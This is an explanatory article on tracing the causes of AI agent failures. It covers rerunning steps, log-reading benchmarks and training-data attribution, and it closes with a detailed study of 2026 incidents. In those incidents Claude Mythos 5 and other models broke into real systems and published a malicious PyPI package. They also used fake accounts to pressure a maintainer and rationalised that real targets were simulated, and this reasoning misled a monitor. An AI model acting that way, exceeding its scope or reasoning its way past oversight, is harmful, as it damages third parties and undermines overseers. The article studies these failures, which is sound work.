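The calculation also takes a lot of computing. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets S, and each requires many repetitions. Shah's software samples orders at random and stops at a fixed budget. Shah checked its accuracy only on two small simulated chains, and the demonstrations use mock tools.

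In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model writes several corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns the steps that follow. The step counts as responsible if any correction makes the run succeed. This is useful for repairs, but a step can count as responsible without having introduced the error, because correcting the final answer could save a run that went wrong much earlier.

### Restoring the moment before the step

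All of these tests require the agent's environment, including its files, tools and random numbers, to be as it was just before the step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a faulty restoration can pass an ordinary check. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state several times, and ran a fixed script instead of a model.

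The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in all conditions, so comparing only final results would also have missed the error.

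Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the methods they examined reported how often a restored run matched the original. Shah's software is designed to measure this, but Shah gives no figure. With models that companies run on their own servers, an exact match may be impossible, so the investigator has to compare many repetitions of the edited and unedited runs.

Correcting an error in the agent's history does not undo the error's effects elsewhere. If the loan agent has already overwritten a credit file, removing the mistake from its history leaves it with a correct history and a damaged file, a combination that may never occur in practice. That test measures only the effect the mistake had through the agent's history. To measure its full effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the mistake or repair the file as well.

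### Naming the faulty step by reading the log

Rerunning agents takes time and computing power, so most researchers have tried to get language models to find the faulty step by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, the model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

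Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They read the logs but did not rerun the agents with corrected steps, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. The benchmark's correct answers are therefore the experts' shared judgements of what a rerun would have shown.

GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at identifying the decisive step when it read the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Both results are averages over two kinds of system, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the task.

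Later methods map how information passes between steps before choosing one. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right step in 50.0% of runs from automatically designed systems and 32.8% from a hand-built one, still using GPT-4o. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, used the newer model GLM-5.2 and identified the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%, the best results of the eight methods they compared. The same model found the right step in only 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log without DeFA, so most of the gain came from the method.

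In one run, for example, an agent retrieved a table of top-grossing films, but a later step left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison between two rankings, so the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA followed the table through the log and identified the comparison as the error, as the experts had. Both methods use a model to judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, without running the correction.

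A model that judges a step from a finished log also has the later steps and the outcome in its input. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* warns that this biases the judgement, because the later steps and the outcome are consequences of the step being judged. The model can mistake a reasonable choice for an error because the run failed.

A larger successor, Who&When Pro, does not rely on expert opinion, because its developers inserted one error into each run at a known step. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text-based runs. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that inserted errors can be recognisable without causal tracing. In the two systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple word-based classifier that examined each step separately found 95% and 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning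 almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on that system scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to later steps.

### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared reading an agent's logs with rerunning the agent. They restarted coding agents from many points in the agents' failed runs to estimate V, the chance of success from each point. The loss at a step is how much V falls across that step, which is essentially Du and colleagues' advantage with the opposite sign.

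This measure also works on Mahale's chain if V stands for the expected outcome. V starts at 0.5, stays there after the first idle step, rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after the second idle step and reaches 1 after the tool call. Both idle steps therefore score zero, even with fresh draws. The retrieval changes V by 0.45, including in runs where the tool call later reverses its value. Comparing neighbouring steps avoids both problems in Mahale's example. It measures how each step changed the average outcome across all the ways the run could have continued.

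For the first of the two agents they studied, Shen and colleagues restarted each of 47 failed runs an average of 331 times to measure where the chance of success fell. Four advanced models read the logs and named the first mistake in each run, but only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. The researchers directly measured 95 of the steps the models named and found no drop at 64 of them. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human expert was better at recognising the successful runs, but the researchers could check 10 of the steps the expert named, and 5 of those showed no drop.

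The named steps may still contain mistakes despite these results, because Shen and colleagues measure whether the agent did worse than it usually does at that point. If an agent always misreads a particular file, the misreading causes no loss, because V already allows for it. Correcting the misreading might still rescue the run, in which case the misreading would be a decisive error by Who&When's definition.

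The measured losses were still useful for choosing where to restart a run. Restarting at the steps they indicated raised the estimated success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models had named lowered it slightly. However, the researchers could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, and they discarded any whose replayed output didn't match the record. An investigator with a single disputed refusal may have no other run to use if that one can't be reconstructed.

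Mahale has proposed a similar comparison for the records that companies already keep. It would rank the steps of a regulated decision by how long each took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action, all of which monitoring tools display, and compare these rankings with the steps' total effects, measured with fixed draws. Mahale predicts that the rankings will match poorly, that recent and wordy steps will rank too high, and that some decisive steps will appear negligible. Mahale had no access to a live system of this kind, so the experiment has not been run. Shen and colleagues ran a related test, but on models that read the logs of coding agents, so it remains unknown whether the steps that caused a lender's refusals can be identified from its ordinary logs.

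## Tracing a decision back to training

A debt ratio of 45% leads a model to produce a refusal only if training made it respond to high debt ratios that way. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes, which set off an effect, from structuring causes, which make the trigger produce that effect. Moving a mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are structuring causes.

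*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) gives the example of a thermostat. A fall in temperature turns on the heater, but only because someone wired the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. That person helped cause the heating by installing the wiring it depended on. In a language model, the weights correspond to the wiring, and training corresponds to the person who installed it.

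The tests described so far held the weights fixed, as part of Halpern's context. To trace a decision back to training, an investigator has to treat the weights as a variable that depends on the training texts, their order and the random numbers used in training. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe a causal chain from training data to weights to activations to output, with different research fields working on different parts.

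According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not how it causes each single movement. Explaining a model's decision by its training raises the same problem. Training texts about unpaid debts may explain why a model tends to refuse applicants at 45%, even if they didn't change the outcome for this applicant.

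### Retraining without one example

Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more or less likely. The ideal test is to train the model again without example z, keep everything else the same, and compare:

effect(z) = loss on the output without z − loss on the output with z

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the output, so a positive effect means that z made the output more likely.

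Testing every example this way takes one training run per example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) puts the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 3.2 billion documents. Even a single comparison is hard to interpret, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) notes that removing one example at a time is very sensitive to this randomness and can miss the effects of groups of examples.

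Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by removing many examples at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, which require training many models on random subsets of the data. A linear regression then predicts the output based on which examples each subset contained, and each example's coefficient estimates its influence. TRAK, which requires less compute, treats the trained model as approximately linear and averages over a small number of models.

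### Estimating the effect from one trained model

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now reduce the weight of example z by a small amount ε. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the gradient must again be zero:

∇L_train(θ_ε) − ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Here L_train is the original average loss. Its gradient is zero at θ*, and close to θ* it is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Therefore

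θ_ε − θ* ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the output q gives the change in that loss. Removing z completely means setting ε to 1/n, so

effect(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The estimate is large and positive when learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that also makes q more likely.

A model with one parameter gives a small example. The parameter is the score for "Deny" minus the score for "Approve" when debts are 45% of income. The model is trained on ten past applications, six denied and four approved, and learns a probability p = 0.6 for "Deny". The gradient is p − 1 = −0.4 for a denial and p = 0.6 for an approval, and H is p(1 − p) = 0.24. The output being traced is "Deny", so its gradient is also −0.4. Removing one denial from the training data should raise the loss on that output by (1/10)(−0.4)(−0.4)/0.24 = 0.067.

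| Removed from training | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining | New probability of "Deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denial | +0.067 | +0.077 | 55.6% |
| One approval | −0.100 | −0.105 | 66.7% |
| All six denials | +0.400 | unlimited | 0% |

The estimates are good for single examples but not for the whole group, because adding up the six small effects would leave "Deny" at about 40%.

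For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid computing the full matrix, all of which also compress the gradients. GradSim leaves H out and only measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradients vary together across examples. K-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of H as a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 2.8 × 10¹⁴ numbers with about 34 million.

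The researchers also scale all gradients to the same length so a few unusually large ones don't dominate. The scores then rank the examples but no longer predict the size of a change.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and H often has no inverse. The standard fixes make the formula computable but make it a less accurate estimate of the effect of removing a training example.

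### Finding the same words in the training data

OLMoTrace takes a simpler approach, which works on all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. It searches for stretches of the model's response that occur there word for word:

1. It finds every matching stretch that is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them with BM25, a search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

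The software has already sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so a search works much like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing took about 4.5 seconds for responses that averaged 458 tokens.

In one case, OLMo solved a competition maths problem and OLMoTrace found a line of the calculation in the model's training data. The model may have learned the step from that document, or from many others that worded it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as having a causal effect on the output. If a loan decision consists only of the word "Deny", OLMoTrace has hardly any text to match.

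Text matching can also miss a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which the developers of another tool renamed variables and other identifiers in code. After the renaming, OLMoTrace often stopped ranking the true source first for longer passages.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a training text that matches a problem differs from finding one that influenced the model. The researchers put copies of some benchmark maths problems into a small model's training data. AirRep, a tool that compares learned representations of texts, found the copies about equally often whether the model had memorised the problems (89.8%) or not (94.2%).

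LoGRA, a gradient-based method, placed 62.1% of the copies among its most extreme scores, compared with about 1.1% expected by chance. Some of these scores were strongly negative, as if the copy had made the right answer less likely.

### How well the scores predict real retraining

The most common test of attribution scores is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data, predict each subset's effect on the output by adding up the scores of its examples, and measure how well the predicted ranking of the subsets matches the real one. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

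Dagli and colleagues' own method, STRIDE, does well on this test by current standards. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small correction to the model's outputs for each of several hundred random subsets, which imitates the effect of training on that subset. If y holds the measured effects on one output and M records which examples are in which subset, the influences w must satisfy

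y ≈ M w.

Because there are far more examples than subsets, many different w would fit. STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter for any one output, so it chooses a w in which most influences are zero.

On four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE scored 0.158 to 0.179 and LoGRA scored 0.113 to 0.127. These scores are low. By another measure that Dagli and colleagues report, STRIDE would order two random subsets correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attribution to fine-tuning data, the smaller set used to adapt a finished model, was sometimes easier. STRIDE scored 0.16 to 0.40 there, and AirRep reached 0.46 on one dataset.

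Random subsets are a hard test because most of the examples in them have little to do with the output. An easier test removes only the highest-scoring documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran this test on a benchmark of factual questions and retrained the model eight times. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8%, and removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, lowered it by 30%.

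The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. This factor was 0.4 in the loan example, but it would be 0.01 for a model that gives "Deny" a probability of 0.99, so the text that taught a model a fact stands out less the better the model has learned it. Yu and colleagues then changed the loss to remove this factor, and the drop for TRAK grew to 40%. The drop for EK-FAC grew to 46% when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

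These results show that the best methods can find groups of documents that matter for an answer, but not that the top-ranked document made a difference by itself.

Retraining takes so much compute that some evaluations use a substitute, the tail-patch test, which briefly trains the finished model on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the output's probability changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies mainly on this test and confirms the results with full retraining. In tail-patch tests of STRIDE's rankings of pre-training data, the difference between top-ranked and random examples was at most about 1%, and 2 of the 12 differences had the wrong sign.

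The choice of method also affects which examples an investigator would report. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but agreement between different kinds was low. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing a language model's data.

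A plausible explanation can make an attribution seem more certain than it is. Given the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the model OLMo-2-7B continued "not be shut down". STRIDE traced this continuation to advice for federal contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown. The advice may have contributed, but the match might also reflect only that both texts refer to shutting down. Only retraining the model without the advice could show whether it affected the output.

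### When many examples teach the same thing

In the loan example, removing any one of the six denials still leaves "Deny" more likely than "Approve", so if the software always picks the most probable word, none of the six passes the but-for test. "Approve" becomes more likely only when at least three denials are removed, and there are 20 ways to choose three. This is overdetermination again, and it gets worse with more data. With six million denials and four million approvals, removing one denial would change the probability by less than one part in ten million.

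Real training texts rarely repeat a fact in identical words, but repeating it in different words has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but with 50 per fact it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive. Several gradient methods found nearly all the documents for the simpler kind of fact when they used the new loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

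Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. On facts with enough support in the data, the first model's accuracy was 20.5% and the second's was 3.2 percentage points lower. The second model also got some facts right that the first had got wrong. With less text about Warsaw, for example, it could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

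The researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact the second model failed to learn. Only 19% of these sentences contained both parts of the fact, and 66% contained just one. Sentences with one part may still have mattered, since frequent mentions of Paris make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about capitals. A model's tendency to refuse at 45% could similarly come from a very large number of texts about debt, few of which mention a loan decision.

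STRIDE provides only weak evidence for the opposite, that few examples mattered. It typically gave a non-zero influence to only 53 to 56 pre-training examples per output, but its method searches for short lists. On the fine-tuning datasets, the typical number was between about 17,000 and 81,000.

### The order of training, and rewards

The influence formula treats training as a search for the minimum of an average, so the order of the examples makes no difference. In practice, a model processes examples in sequence, and later examples can strengthen or overwrite what it learned earlier. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attributions changed with the stage of training. Some methods, such as TracIn, follow the gradients throughout training, which requires access to more than the finished model. Sindlinger and colleagues did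 not test whether an example's position in training affects how easy it is to find, and they used a single random seed.

Reinforcement learning makes the ideal test harder to define. In this later stage, the model produces outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, so the model's earlier weights help create its training examples. Leaving out one early output would change the weights and every output that followed. Dagli and colleagues name reinforcement learning as an open problem for STRIDE.

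A decision may also stem from the reward rule rather than any training example. Google tested one such rule by retraining, comparing runs with and without the mistaken penalty on written reasoning. Ranking the training texts by influence would not have revealed the mistake.

### Who can look, and how far back

All of these methods need the training data, and most also need the weights. Liu and colleagues could build OLMoTrace because the OLMo models are fully open, but companies often keep their training data secret. Meta and Alibaba released the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models in the mortgage audit, but not the training texts, so neither a lender nor an applicant could search those texts for the source of a refusal. With a closed model, only the developer can search for a cause in training, as Anthropic did in 2026 for its models' unintended actions.

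A lender that trains its own small model on past applications is in a better position. Yan and colleagues fit a linear model to such a network's internal representation and split each decision score exactly into contributions from individual training cases:

score(x, a) = Σ α_i(x) r_i(a)

Here r_i(a) is the recorded return of action a in case i, and α_i(x) depends on how the network represents that case and the new application x. The contributions describe the fitted model, which may choose a different action from the network. They also don't predict the effect of removing a case, because retraining without it could change how the network represents all the others.

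Data preparation shapes the influential records. For example, a refusal may depend on past applications whose missing debt figures someone filled in with an average. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches for such errors. The software uses influence functions or TracIn to list the training rows that most affected a prediction, then traces each row back through a graph of the steps that prepared the data. The graph covers whole datasets, rows and single values, and the user can inspect the code behind each step.

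The graph records what the preparation code did to a row, but the link from the row to the refusal is only an estimate. To confirm that the filled-in figures caused the refusal, the lender would have to correct them, retrain the model and resubmit the application. If the model is small, the lender can repeat this test many times, which would also show how often the decision changes by chance.

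## How investigators looked for the causes of one model's actions in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. It said the models appeared to have attacked these systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. The investigators wrote that they should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

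The July explanation was that something led the models to believe their targets were simulated, and that this belief led them to attack. The main evidence for both steps was the models' written reasoning, which can omit real influences and include others that made no difference.

### A false premise and a malicious package

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic deployed in June 2026, worried the investigators most. It was prompted to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network and told that it had no internet access, but it was not told which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the model reached the internet after about 30 actions. It later published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

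In its written reasoning, the model treated almost everything it encountered as part of a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. At action 81, it noted that an anti-bot check looked like the real internet. One action later, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

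### The same evidence without the context

The investigators tested whether the model could have recognised a real system. They showed each tool output from the run separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the outputs as real for only about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of a simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

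The two figures measure slightly different things. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read the prompt's false statement about internet access, which gave the model some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The test shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and that something in the run's context changed how it interpreted it.

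To find out when this changed, the investigators stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, soon after it committed to the upload plan, the model said they might in almost 90% of its answers. By action 250 the rate was about 15%. The rate also changed abruptly after compactions, in which software replaces the earlier transcript with a summary to save space. It fell to near zero after the first compaction, stayed there while the model published the package, and jumped to about 40% after the second. The answers may therefore have depended on the wording of the summaries as well as on the evidence.

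The model's answers also changed with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Contradictory answers can't all be accurate reports of one belief, so the investigators could not determine from these questions what the model believed.

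### Changing the evidence and watching the actions

To test whether the model's beliefs affected its actions, the investigators edited the transcript and resampled the next five turns, using another Claude model to simulate the tool outputs. They did this at action 58, while the model was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload.

Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. At action 67, the model stated that its target might be real in about 11% of continuations without these signs and 88% with them, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% either way. At action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

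If doubting that the situation was simulated had been enough to stop the model, these actions should have become rarer. But a model can state that a target might be real without accepting that it is. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was dealing with either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

A more direct edit did change the model's behavior. The investigators added one line to a tool's output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Part of the July explanation therefore still holds, because the model avoided the target when the transcript plainly identified it as real. Strong hints that the target was real were not enough to make the model avoid it.

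Chance also played a part, since the model often acted differently when it continued from the same point. The resampling used new random draws, so these rates describe the model's tendencies rather than the original run. The rates also depend on the measure. In another test from action 67 that covered only the next turn, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. Anthropic used other language models to classify the outcomes, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

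The investigators suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already started. They inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came after it:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

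The reminder clearly had an effect, even from three turns back. Anthropic calls the decline in the reminder's effect a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. However, the model may simply have given the reminder less weight because it was older, whatever came in between. Filling the gap with harmless turns would help separate the two explanations.

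### Similar attacks with different causes

In the other two incidents, the same kind of editing pointed to different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In its written reasoning, it called the company real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model attacked an outside system that it believed was another contestant's target, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name.

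| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the real company's system in 69% of continuations |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of continuations |
| Research model | Company details made to look fake | 0% |
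| Research model | Neutral sentence placed in its reasoning | 14% |
| Research model | Statement in its reasoning that the target was real | 100% |

For Opus 4.7, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The July explanation was therefore wrong for this model, though it may still be right for Mythos 5.

The research model's decision to stop depended on evidence that the company was real, because it never stopped when that evidence looked fake. But the evidence was rarely enough to stop it, and in most continuations the attack went on for at least ten more actions. Someone who read only the original transcript would have concluded that the model stops when it recognises a real victim. The neutral sentence is a useful control because it shows that inserting even neutral text can change the result.

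### Reading the model's activations

The investigators also looked for signs that the model's activations did not match its words. A natural language autoencoder learns to compress an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text and then rebuild the activation from that text. People can read the text as a description of what the activation represents, but it can be confabulated, which means it sounds plausible but does not match the activation.

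Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing similar appeared in the surrounding text. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real one.

A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It registered words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

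Both results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The investigators also found descriptions of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. One was "building a justification for continuing". They point out that this may only describe the text itself, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

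For the research model, investigators found such signals in 10 of 210 answers in which it continued its task, and no reliable ones in answers where it chose to stop. This difference may be due to chance. If the second group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it would have about an even chance of containing no signals even if the underlying rate were the same in both groups.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also trusts them more than resampling, which is sensitive to how the experimenters set it up. This preference may seem surprising after the mistake in July, since resampling is the only one of these methods that tests what caused an action.

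The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### The search through training

The investigators looked for an origin in training by comparing models and stages of training. They wrote 12 simulated scenarios, ran each five times per model, and had a language model score the biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older Claude models scored between 4.5 and 5.9, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. These scores alone don't explain why Mythos 5 acted more harmfully than older models in Anthropic's replications of the incidents.

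Investigators also searched the reinforcement learning records. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as rationalising the use of a loophole, fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model's reasoning justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that a website or program was simulated, which it was. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may bias models towards treating ambiguous situations as simulated.

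The strongest evidence comes from training two versions of Mythos 5 from the same midway point. One received a wider range of alignment exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had tried early versions of such exercises but left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The company now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

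This comes closer to the ideal retraining test than ranking training examples by their estimated influence does. But the scores are averages over simulated scenarios, so they don't show that the extra exercises would have prevented the PyPI attack. Anthropic found no single root cause.

### Two investigations of a second incident

Mythos 5 also acted against real people in July during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

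Unlike Anthropic's evaluations, these tests had internet access on purpose. The institute was more cautious about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been in July, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was taking real-world action. It named several contributing causes, including errors in some prompts that made the task seem impossible within its limits. Those errors can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

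On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published a further investigation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model would receive after a compaction, just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an outsider and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

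With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. As in the PyPI case, telling the model directly what to do had far more effect than giving it evidence about the target.

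The original summary had misleadingly used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these words in all their experiments. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the words were not necessary to keep the attack going, though they may have contributed to the original attack.

The researchers also asked the model whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although human developers use such files too. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated.

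Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack continued. Yet in 18 of 25 runs, a separate model judged that the new evidence pointed away from any connection between the maintainer and the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it complete the task. The pattern supports this, but most of the evidence comes from answers to direct questions, and the researchers knew little about how Anthropic trained the model.

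Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same events, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two October investigations. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved much better. These findings are only partly independent, because the teams worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an outside evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

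Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour, while the institute cannot rule out that these models behaved better because they recognised a test of their alignment. In the institute's larger test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic's comparison of two training branches supports the training explanation, but it also relied on simulated scenarios, and the extra exercises might have made the model better at recognising tests.

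The measured rates also depend heavily on the test. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. Anthropic's own simulated scenarios, described in September, counted a wider range of harmful actions, and the model that ran them tried to provoke those actions. The rates there were 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5.

### Which links the evidence supports

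Across the two incidents, some links in Mythos 5's causal chain have much better support than others:

| Proposed link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Internet access made attacks on real systems possible | Established |
| The absence of a clear prohibition or scope reminder allowed the attack to continue | Established as a tendency, since adding one stopped most continuations |
| A belief that the target was simulated caused the attack | Not established, because the model's actual belief is unknown and its stated doubts had little effect |
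| Earlier actions made the model more likely to continue | Supported, but not separated from the age of the instruction |
| Pressure to complete the task biased its reasoning | Plausible, with mostly indirect evidence |
| Too little alignment training contributed | Supported for biased reasoning in general, but not tested on either attack |

### The limits of replaying events in simulation

The investigators could not safely repeat the attacks on the real internet, so they replayed them with language models generating the tools' replies. A model that called its environment simulated was therefore correct in the replay, though it had been wrong in the original run. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 said that something was fake in every run in which it took a severely harmful action. In 76% of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted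 that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Such runs can show what the model does once it decides that something is fake, but they are a poor test of how readily it would mistake something real for fake.

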